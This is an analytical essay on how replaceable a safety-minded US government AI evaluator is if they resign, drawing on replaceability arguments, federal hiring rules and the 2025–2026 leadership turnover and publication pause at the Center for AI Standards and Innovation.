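# Who replaces a safety-minded official who resigns, and how much difference staying makes

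## What it means for an official to be replaceable

An AI evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and reports the results. Some evaluators work for governments. Suppose one of them works in a small public office whose new leaders think it should not exist or should serve a quite different purpose. The evaluator can stay and do whatever the new leaders still allow, or resign and work elsewhere. The effect of resigning depends a lot on who would do the work afterwards, and how well. The public would lose little if an equally good person took over the next month, but might lose a great deal if nobody did.

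The best-documented American office of this kind is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assesses the safety of new AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

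Replaceability is the share of a person's work that would get done anyway if that person were not in the job. Counterfactual impact is what happens when a person acts, minus what would have happened otherwise. The usual illustration is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations, an example Benjamin Todd describes in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a 2015 article from 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to people who want to do good. The surgeon seems to have saved 100 lives, but someone else would probably have taken the job and saved many of the same patients, so the counterfactual impact is smaller.

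In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discuss a hypothetical doctor who appears to have saved 100 lives, only 10 of which depended on that doctor. Todd divides the second number by the first to get a "replaceability factor" of 10%. Confusingly, this factor goes down as people become easier to replace, so the doctor is 90% replaceable in the ordinary sense.

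### Four ways of counting

Subtracting the work of one successor is only one way to calculate the evaluator's impact. *Impact above Replacement* (Grunewald, 2022) sets out four, which give very different answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator finds ten serious flaws a year in AI models before their release.

On the naive view, a person's impact is whatever that person produces, regardless of what a successor would produce. By this measure, the evaluator's impact is the ten flaws they find each year, and resigning would lose all ten.

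On the single comparison view, the evaluator's impact is what they produce minus what the next person would have produced in the same post. If the evaluator finds ten flaws and the likely successor, who now works at an auditing company, would find six, the evaluator's impact is four. Grunewald thinks this way of counting is common among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) but wrong, because the successor leaves a job that someone less able then takes, and so on.

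The replacement view is based on a baseball statistic, Wins Above Replacement, which compares a player with the substitute the team would otherwise have called up. The view compares the evaluator with someone barely good enough to get any job in the field. If the evaluator finds ten flaws and that person would have found three in the same job, the evaluator's impact is seven flaws.

The last measure is the difference between two whole worlds, one in which the evaluator stays and one in which the evaluator leaves. Grunewald calls this the God view, since only an omniscient being could calculate it, and treats it as the correct answer that the other three approximate. In a crude version, the evaluator's departure reduces the number of flaws the office finds from ten a year to six. The auditing company loses someone who was finding five and hires a newcomer to the field who finds two. Together,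 the two employers now find seven fewer flaws a year. But the evaluator finds four a year at a nonprofit with poorer access to unreleased models, so the resignation reduces the total by three. If the evaluator found eight there instead, the total would rise by one.

The same evaluator has an impact of ten, four, seven or three, depending on the method, and the last figure would be negative if the evaluator had a better outside job. The first three methods leave out what the evaluator does next, which may be the largest part of the total. They also assume that somebody fills the post. If nobody does, the office misses all ten flaws the evaluator would have found, while the auditing company loses nothing. Even if the evaluator finds four flaws at the nonprofit, six fewer are found overall because of the resignation.

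Grunewald ran simulations to see how often each shortcut led to the same career choice as the whole-world sum. In one scenario, a person had to choose between a large field, with 1,000 people and 100 jobs, and a small one, with 100 people and 10 jobs. Talent was the same in both, so neither field had a clear advantage. The whole-world sum favoured the large field in 49% of runs, the replacement view in 53%, and the single comparison view in only 26%. In a small field, the gap between one person and the next best tends to be wide, which makes each person look hard to replace, but the gap matters less once everyone further down has moved up a place.

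Government AI evaluation is a small field, so this is a fair warning to an evaluator who looks only at the runner-up, but it supports little beyond that. In the simulations, the most talented people always get the best jobs, and no job stays open while people remain to fill it. In reality, leaders who dislike an office can leave its posts open or pick someone for reasons other than talent. Talent in the model is also always above zero, whereas a real successor who wanted to suppress the office's findings could be worse than no successor at all. Grunewald gives only a 15% chance that people trying to do good with their careers would have noticeably more impact if they adopted the replacement view.

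### Why 80,000 Hours changed its emphasis

Replaceability was one of the first ideas that 80,000 Hours promoted, and by 2015 Todd had often seen people misuse it. Some took jobs that might be harmful, reasoning that someone else would otherwise do the same harm. Others dismissed jobs at good nonprofits because they thought someone else would do the same good. Todd still thought the surgeon argument was sound, but it shows only that a person's real impact is less than it looks, not how much less.

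Being replaceable may often reduce an official's impact only modestly. One reason is that the employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and skilled jobs often stay unfilled when the first choice turns them down. This applies fairly strongly to the evaluator. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a civil servant's post on a forum for effective altruists, identifies machine-learning experts willing to work in government as likely to find a job that could otherwise have gone unfilled.

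The top candidate may also be much better than the next. In the conversation with Koehler and colleagues, Todd thought it would not be crazy for the best applicant to have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability would take away at most half of that person's impact. This can happen even when many people apply, because if a few people are far more able than the rest, the gaps between candidates are widest at the top.

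When someone takes a job, the person who would otherwise have taken it does something else. If that other work is also useful, whoever took the job deserves some credit for it. Koehler objected that this works only while other good jobs exist. If the field has a hundred worthwhile posts and a hundred and one people, the person left without a post can do very little useful work. Todd agreed that such a shortage would make people more replaceable.

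Todd guessed that supply and demand in the labour market cut a person's impact by about half on average, a figure Koehler called "suspiciously convenient". The extreme cases are more informative. If a profession caps the number of jobs and far more people want them, each person in it is almost fully replaceable. If a young company hires everyone above a certain standard and still has vacancies, a new employee may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty for years. An evaluation office with a fixed headcount and a queue of qualified applicants resembles the capped profession, while one with long-standing vacancies resembles the young company.

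The 2015 post ended with an apology. 80,000 Hours had at times suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. People had assumed that being replaceable cancels all of their direct impact, when it reduces that impact by an unknown amount. Todd worried that the organisation had put people off valuable work, including work at 80,000 Hours itself.

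An official thinking of resigning can overestimate how replaceable they are, both in the good they do and in the harm. "My colleagues will run the tests, so nobody loses if I go" assumes the official is fully replaceable, as does "someone else would sign the watered-down report, so it does no harm if I sign it." If the official is only 50% replaceable in each case, resigning loses half of their good work and they are responsible for half of the harm done by signing, neither of which is small if the work matters.

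Todd advised giving replaceability fairly low priority, because it is so hard to estimate, and looking first at how good the organisation is and how well the job fits. Todd wrote that a real answer would need a lot of research on the particular situation. The advice seems right for a graduate comparing careers, but less so for the evaluator. A resignation concerns one post in one office, and an incumbent is unusually well placed to find out a good deal about it, including whether the office is allowed to hire, whether a deputy could step up, and how long the last vacancy lasted.

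### Resigning is not the same as turning down an offer

Nearly all of this thinking is about people deciding whether to take a job. Someone who already holds the job is in a different position, and only some of the differences favour staying.

The most obvious loss when an official resigns is knowledge. Two candidates competing for an opening would both start without any experience in the post. An evaluator three years into the post knows which tests gave misleading results and whom to call at each AI company, and may hold a security clearance that a newcomer would wait months for. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of Covid-19, when normal hiring was too slow and someone with a clearance might be the only candidate for urgent work. A commenter under the post adds that civil servants with experience in an area can often make the case for new work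 and then do it themselves. A successor can learn most of this, so the loss is greatest in the first months and shrinks afterwards, and a very able successor may eventually outperform the person who left.

The employer's attitude also matters. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a prospective employer what it would do if it could not hire you, which is good advice when the employer wants the work done. Leaders who reject the office's purpose may welcome a resignation because it spares them a dismissal, and asking them about it would reveal that the official is considering leaving. They may also use a shortage of substitutes as a reason to leave the job unfilled, whereas a nonprofit would try to fix the shortage. The civil servant says explicitly that the reasoning in the post does not cover jobs where the next candidate may hold very different values, as in party politics.

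The value of staying depends on how much more the evaluator could get done than a replacement could under the same leaders. The more those leaders want the evaluator gone, the less likely they are to appoint someone as good, which seems like a strong reason to stay. But they will probably also stop the evaluator from doing much. If neither person could publish a finding or call for a test, the difference between them may be small even if the evaluator is much more skilled.

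Resigning is also hard to undo. An official who resigns can rarely come back under the same leaders, and the post may no longer exist by the time the leaders change. When the prospects are unclear, this is a reason to stay for now and keep the option of resigning later, but only for an official who would leave if things got worse. Officials also don't always get to choose whether they stay. ABC News reports that CAISI hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days.

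### What can happen to the post

After a resignation, the post can go one of five ways.

- **It stays empty.** Colleagues pick up some of the duties and the rest lapse. The government can still hire someone later.
- **Someone covers it.** An acting official performs the duties for a time, often on top of another job. This happened at CAISI in July 2026, when its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. As Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported, that left the centre without a permanent head. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, named the stand-in as Arvind Raman, who already ran NIST.
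- **The government abolishes it.** Nobody can be hired into it, and a later government that wants the work done must first create the post again.
- **Someone less expert takes it, or someone with other priorities.** The organisation chart looks as it did before, which makes this loss the easiest to miss from outside.
- **A comparable expert takes it.** Only here does the surgeon example fit well, and even then the newcomer needs time to learn the job.

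After an official resigns, an acting official can cover the post for a year before the government abolishes it. The work can also move elsewhere while the post remains. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

Filling the director's post also does not determine how much of the office's work continues. In November 2026, while Raman was still acting director, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on the centre's draft guidance for evaluators ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI). A single figure for the director's replaceability would hide the fact that work on guidance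 survived the director's loss while the publication of research did not.

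## What happens to a government post after a resignation

No general rule requires a US federal office to replace a technical employee who resigns. Several people must approve hiring a successor, and any of them can stop the process by not acting.

### From resignation to replacement

The evaluator's manager usually makes the first decisions. Before the evaluator leaves, the manager divides the work among colleagues, picks a new team leader if the evaluator led a team, and drops whatever nobody has time for.

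On 15 October 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (White House, 2025). It allows a federal agency to fill a vacant civilian post only if the agency's Strategic Hiring Committee approves, with some exceptions.

In *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, Vought and Kupor (2025), the heads of the White House budget office and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), then explained how these committees should work. They asked for five to nine members, with a political appointee as chair and political appointees in the majority, and told committees not to "routinely defer to the recommendations of others". A manager can argue that the office cannot test new models without another evaluator, but the committee members may know little about AI testing.

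If the committee agrees, the agency works out what tasks and skills the job involves and advertises it on USAJOBS, the government's job site. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes this process and a requirement, in place since May 2025, that adverts for all but the most junior jobs include four essay questions. One asks how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. An expert who shares the departing evaluator's worries may not want to answer that question. The agency then assesses the applicants, and a hiring official chooses one, who must pass background checks before starting and may also need a security clearance.

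Hiring across the federal government took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, according to Office of Personnel Management figures reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The administration wants to cut this to under 80 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 48 days as of March 2026, though it may count the days differently.

These averages leave out part of the wait. OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* counts from the day the agency validates the manager's need to hire, which may be long after the last person left. Suppose an evaluator leaves on 1 March and the agency validates the need for a successor on 1 May. At the 2024 average of 101 days, the successor would start on about 10 August. The post would have been empty for more than five months, but only 101 days would count towards the average. The average also covers only completed hires, so posts that are never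 filled do not raise it.

### Stopping the process quietly

Leaders who want to eliminate the post can prevent a hire in many ways without any announcement. A manager who knows their views may never request a replacement. The guidance lets agencies collect their divisions' requests in batches, so a request can wait for the next batch, and the committee can then postpone its decision. Leaders can also leave the post out of the agency's annual staffing plan, advertise it at a junior grade or with different duties, or advertise it and choose nobody.

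Outsiders can see very little of this process. The advert is usually the first public sign that an agency means to refill a post. If no advert appears, the request may have been refused or delayed, or the manager may never have made one. The committee must notify OPM of the hires it approves, but the order does not require it to report the ones it turns down.

Leaders can also abolish the post and spend the money on something else, within whatever limits Congress has put on the agency's budget. This is easier once the evaluator has left, because abolishing an occupied post normally requires a reduction in force, the government's formal layoff procedure. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes how courts temporarily paused many of these layoffs in 2025. Congress then generally barred agencies from spending money on them between 12 November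 2025 and 30 January 2026. These obstacles do little to protect an empty post, since there is no one to lay off. An evaluator who stays may therefore help keep the post in existence, even in a year when they get little done.

### What the Vacancies Act limits

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the best-known law on government vacancies, limits who can stand in for a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate, and for how long. O'Connell (2025), a law professor at Stanford, puts the number of Senate-confirmed posts at over 1,100, or only about one in 2,000 federal civilian jobs.

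When one of these officials leaves, the "first assistant" takes over by default. In a cabinet department, the deputy secretary is first assistant to the secretary. The president can instead choose an official whom the Senate has already confirmed for another post, or a senior employee of the same agency. That employee must have worked there for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy and be at or above GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale. Under the Act, only the president can make this choice, not the head of the agency.

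An acting official can serve for 210 days, or 300 at the start of an administration. They can also serve while the Senate considers a nominee and for another 210 days if the nomination fails, and the same applies to a second nominee. These periods can add up to years.

Even then, an agency can easily avoid the limit. Most duties of a Senate-confirmed post do not legally belong to that post alone, so the agency can delegate them to a lower official, who "performs the duties" without the acting title. Delegation generally has no time limit, and O'Connell describes it as a way around the Act.

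Long gaps at this level are common. In four years, Presidents Bush, Obama and Trump nominated nobody for 13%, 15% and 26% of vacant Senate-confirmed posts respectively. They may have had little to fear from voters. Miller and Piper (2024), in *Acting(s) without consequence*, ran three survey experiments on President Biden's use of acting officials. They found little evidence that people thought worse of Biden when told that an acting official was in charge, even when they were also told how this can weaken an agency. People did think worse of the agency, but only after a conspicuous failure.

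The Act does not cover AI evaluators or CAISI's director, because their jobs do not need a Senate vote. The 210-day limit therefore does not apply to CAISI's acting director, Arvind Raman. For most technical posts, leaders can have someone cover the work indefinitely and are under no legal pressure to name a permanent successor.

### Appointees, career staff and temporary experts

Political appointees who do not need Senate confirmation are the easiest to replace. The October 2025 order exempts most of them from the hiring committees, and agency heads appointed by the president can approve the rest. Leaders who dislike an office can therefore leave an evaluator's career post empty and give its duties to a political appointee.

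A career civil servant's post has to be filled through the full hiring process, and the newcomer has less protection than the person who left. New career staff serve a probationary or trial period, generally of one or two years, during which they are much easier to dismiss. In early 2025, OPM suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in a newsletter on AI policy, reports that nearly everyone at the institute, CAISI's predecessor, was on probation at the time. OPM later clarified that it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived. For a year or more, a successor who is just as skilled and cares about the same things therefore risks more by disagreeing with the leadership than an evaluator who has finished probation.

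Some technical staff join the government for a fixed term. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (December 2025) described a new scheme to recruit technologists at salaries of roughly $130,000 to $195,000. The government wanted 1,000 of them by the end of March 2026. Allwork.Space, a site about the workplace, reports that the jobs last two years and that about 300 people had joined by the time agencies were planning for fiscal year 2027.

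A fixed-term expert who leaves early may be fairly quick to replace. Kupor (2026), in *Guidance on Annual Staffing Plans*, told agencies to use Tech Force's shared lists of candidates, whose technical skills OPM has already tested. But when the term runs out, leaders can let the job end without openly deciding to abolish it.

Universities and some nonprofits can also lend experts to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, for up to two years with an extension of up to two more. When a loan ends, the agency has to arrange another or create a job of its own. The October 2025 order does not mention these loans, so they may let friendly leaders bring in an evaluator without a new hire. However, the order does forbid agencies to get around it by contracting outside the government.

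### The hiring controls of 2025 and 2026

Trump froze federal hiring on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The freeze was due to expire on 15 October 2025, but the order signed that day in effect extended it indefinitely (Government Executive, 2025). GAO still described it as indefinite in June 2026. Before the freeze, a manager with the money could normally refill a post. Under the freeze, a vacant post stays empty unless someone obtains an exemption or, since October 2025, the committee's approval.

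An order of 11 February 2025 also limited agencies to hiring no more than one person for every four who left. On average, a vacated post would then have at most a one-in-four chance of a new hire. An agency would have to weigh an AI evaluator's post against all its other vacancies, which at the Commerce Department include posts for patent examiners and weather forecasters.

In November 2025, Vought and Kupor said that each agency's annual staffing plan, due by 1 December, would replace the ratio once the agency submitted it. Until then, agencies could count only departures from the fiscal year that had begun in October, so they could not use the mass departures of the previous months to justify new hires. The change could help or hurt an evaluator's post, because a plan lets leaders refill all the posts in one office and none in another, whereas a fixed ratio limits every unprotected office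 in much the same way.

The hiring controls have large exceptions. They do not cover posts related to national security, immigration enforcement or public safety, although agencies must consult OPM about which posts qualify. The head of a department can also approve any hire. The Commerce Secretary could therefore approve a new CAISI evaluator without waiting for the committee, or try to persuade OPM that testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons is national security work. If an evaluator's post stays empty for a year, that is partly because someone with the power to make an exception has not made one.

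Kupor's latest guidance, issued on 30 July 2026, makes agencies more likely to hire technical staff of some kind. He told them to reserve posts and money for technology jobs, including AI. They had to submit plans for fiscal year 2027 by 30 September 2026, and a proposed rule would write these annual plans into federal regulations.

But the new technical staff may not do the same work as the person who left. Under the guidance, the reserved posts are meant to deliver efficient, mission-aligned services, which need not include checking other people's AI models for dangerous abilities. The guidance also sets a government-wide target for at least 33% of outside hires to be early in their careers, and calls for agencies to put new posts outside the Washington area where they can. An agency could meet every target even if it replaced a senior evaluator with a recent graduate who builds chatbots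 for a regional office.

Schedule Policy/Career affects how easily an official can be dismissed more than whether a vacant post is refilled. Trump ordered this category on 20 January 2025 for career jobs that influence policy. People in these jobs lose most of their rights to appeal against dismissal. OPM required agencies to identify which posts qualify. It issued a final rule in February 2026 and expected about 50,000 posts to move into the category, though the president must decide each move. The category might cover a manager who drafts national guidance on testing but not an evaluator who only runs tests.

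The rule could make a post easier or harder to refill. Leaders may be more willing to fill it if they can easily dismiss the person they hire, but a good candidate with a secure job elsewhere has more reason to turn it down. The rule also weakens the case for staying, because the evaluator may lose the post anyway.

### How often departures lead to new hires

In 2025, the government hired about one person for every three who left. GAO collected figures from 22 of the largest agencies for January 2025 to 10 January 2026. The scientific agencies hired far fewer people per departure than average.

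| Agency | Departures | Hires | Departures per hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 agencies | 377,722 | 127,360 | 3.0 |
| Homeland Security | 27,934 | 25,728 | 1.1 |
| Commerce | 10,591 | 3,698 | 2.9 |
| Energy | 5,038 | 512 | 9.8 |
| NASA | 4,646 | 412 | 11.3 |
| National Science Foundation | 621 | 41 | 15.1 |

Kupor gave different totals for 2025: about 317,000 departures and 68,000 hires, according to Federal Worker Rights' *DOGE's War on the Federal Workforce by the Numbers* (2025). That is nearly five departures per hire. GAO included temporary staff and counted people who moved to another agency as departures, which may explain part of the difference. The two counts are much closer on the net loss, about 249,000 people by Kupor's count and 256,000 by GAO's.

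Most of that loss came in 2025. OPM's *Workforce Changes*, a public data page, shows a net loss of 258,108 employees between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, only slightly more than Kupor's figure for the end of 2025. Some defence data for September are missing, but hiring appears to have roughly kept pace with departures in 2026. The 2025 ratios are therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to what would happen after a resignation now, at least for the government as a whole.

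The table's near-average figure for Commerce, which contains CAISI, is misleading because most of the department's hires went to the Census Bureau. GAO's figures for the second half of 2025 show that 2,011 of 2,747 hires joined the bureau. Outside the department's three largest parts (the Census Bureau, the patent office, and the weather and oceans agency), Commerce hired only 98 people and lost 799, or about eight departures per hire. This remainder includes NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and several offices that do no science. The American Institute of Physics reported that NIST's staff had shrunk by 17% since Trump took office, compared with about 10% for the government as a whole.

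The figures for highly trained scientists are similar. The magazine *Science* analysed OPM's records and found that 10,109 employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health left in 2025, according to beSpacific's *U.S. government has lost more than 10,000 STEM PhDs*. They made up 3% of all departures but 14% of the government's experts with such degrees. The Daily Beast's *US Government Hit by Exodus of STEM PhDs Under Trump* reported that departures outnumbered hires by 11 to one at 14 research agencies, for a net loss of 4,224 people. At that ratio, the 14 agencies hired only about 420 people with these doctorates all year.

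None of these ratios gives the chance that an agency will refill a particular post. Three departures per hire does not mean that a third of the empty posts were filled, because the new people may have taken different jobs. The Census Bureau's hires, for example, filled no vacancies at NIST. Some departing staff also held posts that no leadership would have refilled, such as temporary jobs that had ended.

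The ratios can also make replacement look rarer than it is. If a colleague from the next team moves into the evaluator's post, the office has a successor, but the agency has not hired anyone and the colleague's old job is now vacant. An acting official does not count as a hire either. The totals also don't show whether the new person has the same expertise or does the same work. To find out what happened to one evaluator's post, someone would have to look for a job advert, compare old and new staff lists, or ask the people who still work there.

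## What followed departures from the US AI safety centre, 2025 to 2026

Reporters covered most changes of director at CAISI, so that post is easier to follow than an evaluator's. Three directors left in under 18 months: Elizabeth Kelly in February 2025, Collin Burns in April 2026 and Chris Fall in July 2026. The centre seems to have had a permanent director for only about three of the 22 months between Kelly's departure and early December 2026.

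| Period | In charge | Background | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | First director, appointed under President Biden | About a year |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | No publicly named head; NIST had an acting director | – | Over 14 months |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | Former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Four days |
| Late April to 20 July 2026 | Chris Fall | Former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science | About three months |
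| Since 20 July 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Director of NIST, former dean of engineering | Four and a half months so far |

### Fourteen months without a director

Kelly left as director of the US AI Safety Institute 16 days after President Trump took office. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) credits her with the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and his plans for the institute were unclear. Kelly made no public complaint and wrote on LinkedIn that she was confident the institute's future was bright.

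NIST does not seem to have named a successor for more than 14 months. Its June 2025 staff announcements covered the institute's conversion into CAISI and listed seven acting officials, but no head for the centre (NIST, 2025). The remaining senior staff presumably made day-to-day decisions.

NIST, the agency above them, had no permanent leader either. Craig Burkhardt, who joined as deputy director in January 2025, was also acting director, according to NIST's *Our Leadership Team*. The director's post does need Senate confirmation, so the Vacancies Act limited how long he could fill it. Axios (2025) calculated that he could serve until about August 2025, though the longer limit for a new administration would have allowed him to stay until about November. NIST had no confirmed director until Raman took office on 30 June 2026, about 17 months after the vacancy began.

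### Two accounts of the Burns case

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Burns, who had most recently worked at Anthropic. He lost the job almost at once, and there are two accounts of why.

In the first account, which MeriTalk relays from the Washington Post's sources, the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic and had him removed, and he was asked to resign. Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

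Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the Commerce Department had chosen Fall while Burns was still onboarding. The department's own account was blander. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said Commerce had decided to go in a different direction. The site first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, then changed the story, which suggests some disagreement over whether he had properly started.

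The two accounts can be reconciled. New employees are often still filling in forms in their first week, so Burns could have been four days into the job and still onboarding. Commerce gave no reason for changing its mind, so its statement does not contradict the Post's explanation. That explanation relies on anonymous sources, but it fits the timing and includes a motive.

On either account, Burns had worked at two leading AI companies and had agreed to take a government job, but the administration turned him away. The centre was limited by whom the leaders would accept, not by a shortage of qualified people, which the usual reasoning about replaceability treats as the main reason a post stays empty.

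The speed of the replacement supports this. The department had gone more than 14 months without naming a director, but once it wanted a new one, it found one in days. Fall joined about a week after the Post's report, according to MeriTalk.

### Fall's resignation and the acting director

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. When Commerce announced his selection, it praised his scientific leadership but did not mention any experience testing AI models. The centre's work still grew at first. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in early May that CAISI was expanding its testing arrangements with AI companies.

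Fall resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that nobody had given a reason. According to Axios' *Scoop*, an official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. This is possible, but Commerce had not called the job temporary when it announced Fall in April, and Raman had been at NIST for only 20 days when Fall resigned. If the official was right, the centre's only director between February 2025 and December 2026 who was meant to stay was Burns, who held the job for four days.

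The resignation also came soon after a dispute over Anthropic's newest models. In June, the Commerce Department put export controls on them because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, mentions the resignation and the dispute together but does not report that one caused the other.

Commerce told CyberScoop that it would hire someone new for the post, and said elsewhere that it expected to announce a director "in the coming weeks". ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre still lacked a permanent leader, and no appointment appears to have become public by early December. Raman, who was dean of engineering at Purdue University according to NIST (2026), has therefore led the centre for longer than Fall did, while also running all of NIST.

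### None of the three is a clean case

None of the three directors was a safety-minded evaluator who left by choice because of what the leaders were doing. To measure what is lost when someone resigns, one would want to follow a case like that and see who took over the work.

- **Kelly** took the job under one president and left soon after the next arrived, which is common for the head of an office. She did not publicly connect her departure with the new government's plans.
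- **Burns** did not choose to leave. His case shows whom the administration would reject, but says nothing about the effect of resigning.
- **Fall** did resign, but gave no public reason. He may have disagreed with the administration, finished a temporary assignment or simply wanted another job.

Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. The count reaches three only if it includes Kelly, who had left more than 17 months earlier. Treating the three departures as one wave of resignations overstates the evidence.

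The gaps in the table are a poor guide to how long an evaluator's post would stay empty, because a director's post is filled differently. The director represents the centre to ministers, companies and Congress, so the White House has a reason to care who holds the post. Leaders may block a candidate for director over a past employer but never look at where an evaluator has worked, since few politicians would know the name of someone who designs and runs tests. However, a department that wants a new director can choose one quickly, as Commerce did in April, while an evaluator's manager may have to get a request past a hiring committee.

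### Who stopped the centre from publishing

The centre's most visible loss is its published evaluations of AI models, and the dates make turnover an unlikely cause. CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, on 30 September 2025, after almost eight months without a named director. It published another on 1 May 2026, about a week after Commerce announced Fall as director. It stopped publishing evaluations in June, while Fall was in post.

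On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced AI models. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

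Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June. In a letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that CAISI's findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI had warned businesses about insecure Chinese models through its work on DeepSeek. He accepted that the NSA should have a role and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

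Budd addressed the letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He copied in five other senior officials, including the Commerce Secretary, but not Fall. The senator evidently thought the decision belonged to officials well above the centre's director.

The pause was still in force in November, five months after it began. Budd had asked questions about it in June, although ABC News dates the first questions from Congress to August.

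The halt in publishing covers the centre's judgements of particular models. NIST still issues the centre's general guidance, including a document on how AI developers should prepare for and respond to incidents, and is taking comments on the draft about evaluation methods until 22 February 2027. An evaluator who stays can therefore still help write advice on how to test a model, but cannot tell the public how a particular model did.

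The centre also still tests models. During the dispute over export controls, Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be accurate, but the public learned the government's view from the company under test, which chooses what to disclose. The government itself may be better informed because an evaluator stayed to run those tests.

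### Names, money and the White House

The centre's two renamings also came from above, and only the first signalled a change of purpose. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, he said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre became industry's main government contact for testing. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, followed Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence". The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with almost the same sentence NIST used in June 2025, with "AI systems" changed to "SI systems".

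The first renaming changed the centre's testing less than many people expected. CAISI continued to evaluate models, although Axios had reported that it would probably turn from safety to speeding up AI development. Someone who resigned in June 2025 because of the new name would have missed at least a year of testing models and publishing some of the results.

The budget of $10 million a year limits the centre whoever runs it. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recommended funding CAISI sufficiently and making it the government's lead agency on AI risks. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,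 wants to write the centre into law as a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder for a later Commerce Secretary to close, though it would not by itself fill any posts.

Control over the centre has moved towards the White House. Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it around April 2026, roughly the month that Burns arrived and left. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to both men. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November, that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which is probably the same change.

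Critics fear that political officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an evaluator whose results reach the White House within a day may influence a decision about a dangerous model but may also come under more pressure to change the results.

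Turnover may have contributed to this shift. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and such problems are more likely when an office has gone over a year without a director. Kratsios and Cairncross might have had less reason to step in if an experienced director whom both sides trusted had been running the centre. This is a guess, and the causation could run the other way. If the White House wanted control of the centre, it had a reason to prefer a weak director or none.

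Not having a director can also do unreported damage. Somebody has to ask for new evaluators, defend the budget and maintain relations with AI companies. Raman can do all of this, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. The renaming and the publication order would very probably have come even if Kelly had stayed. She might have persuaded officials to withhold only the findings on hacking and publish the rest, or secured a few more hires. Either would have helped, but much less than the centre being able to publish rather than not.

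### Paul Christiano stayed

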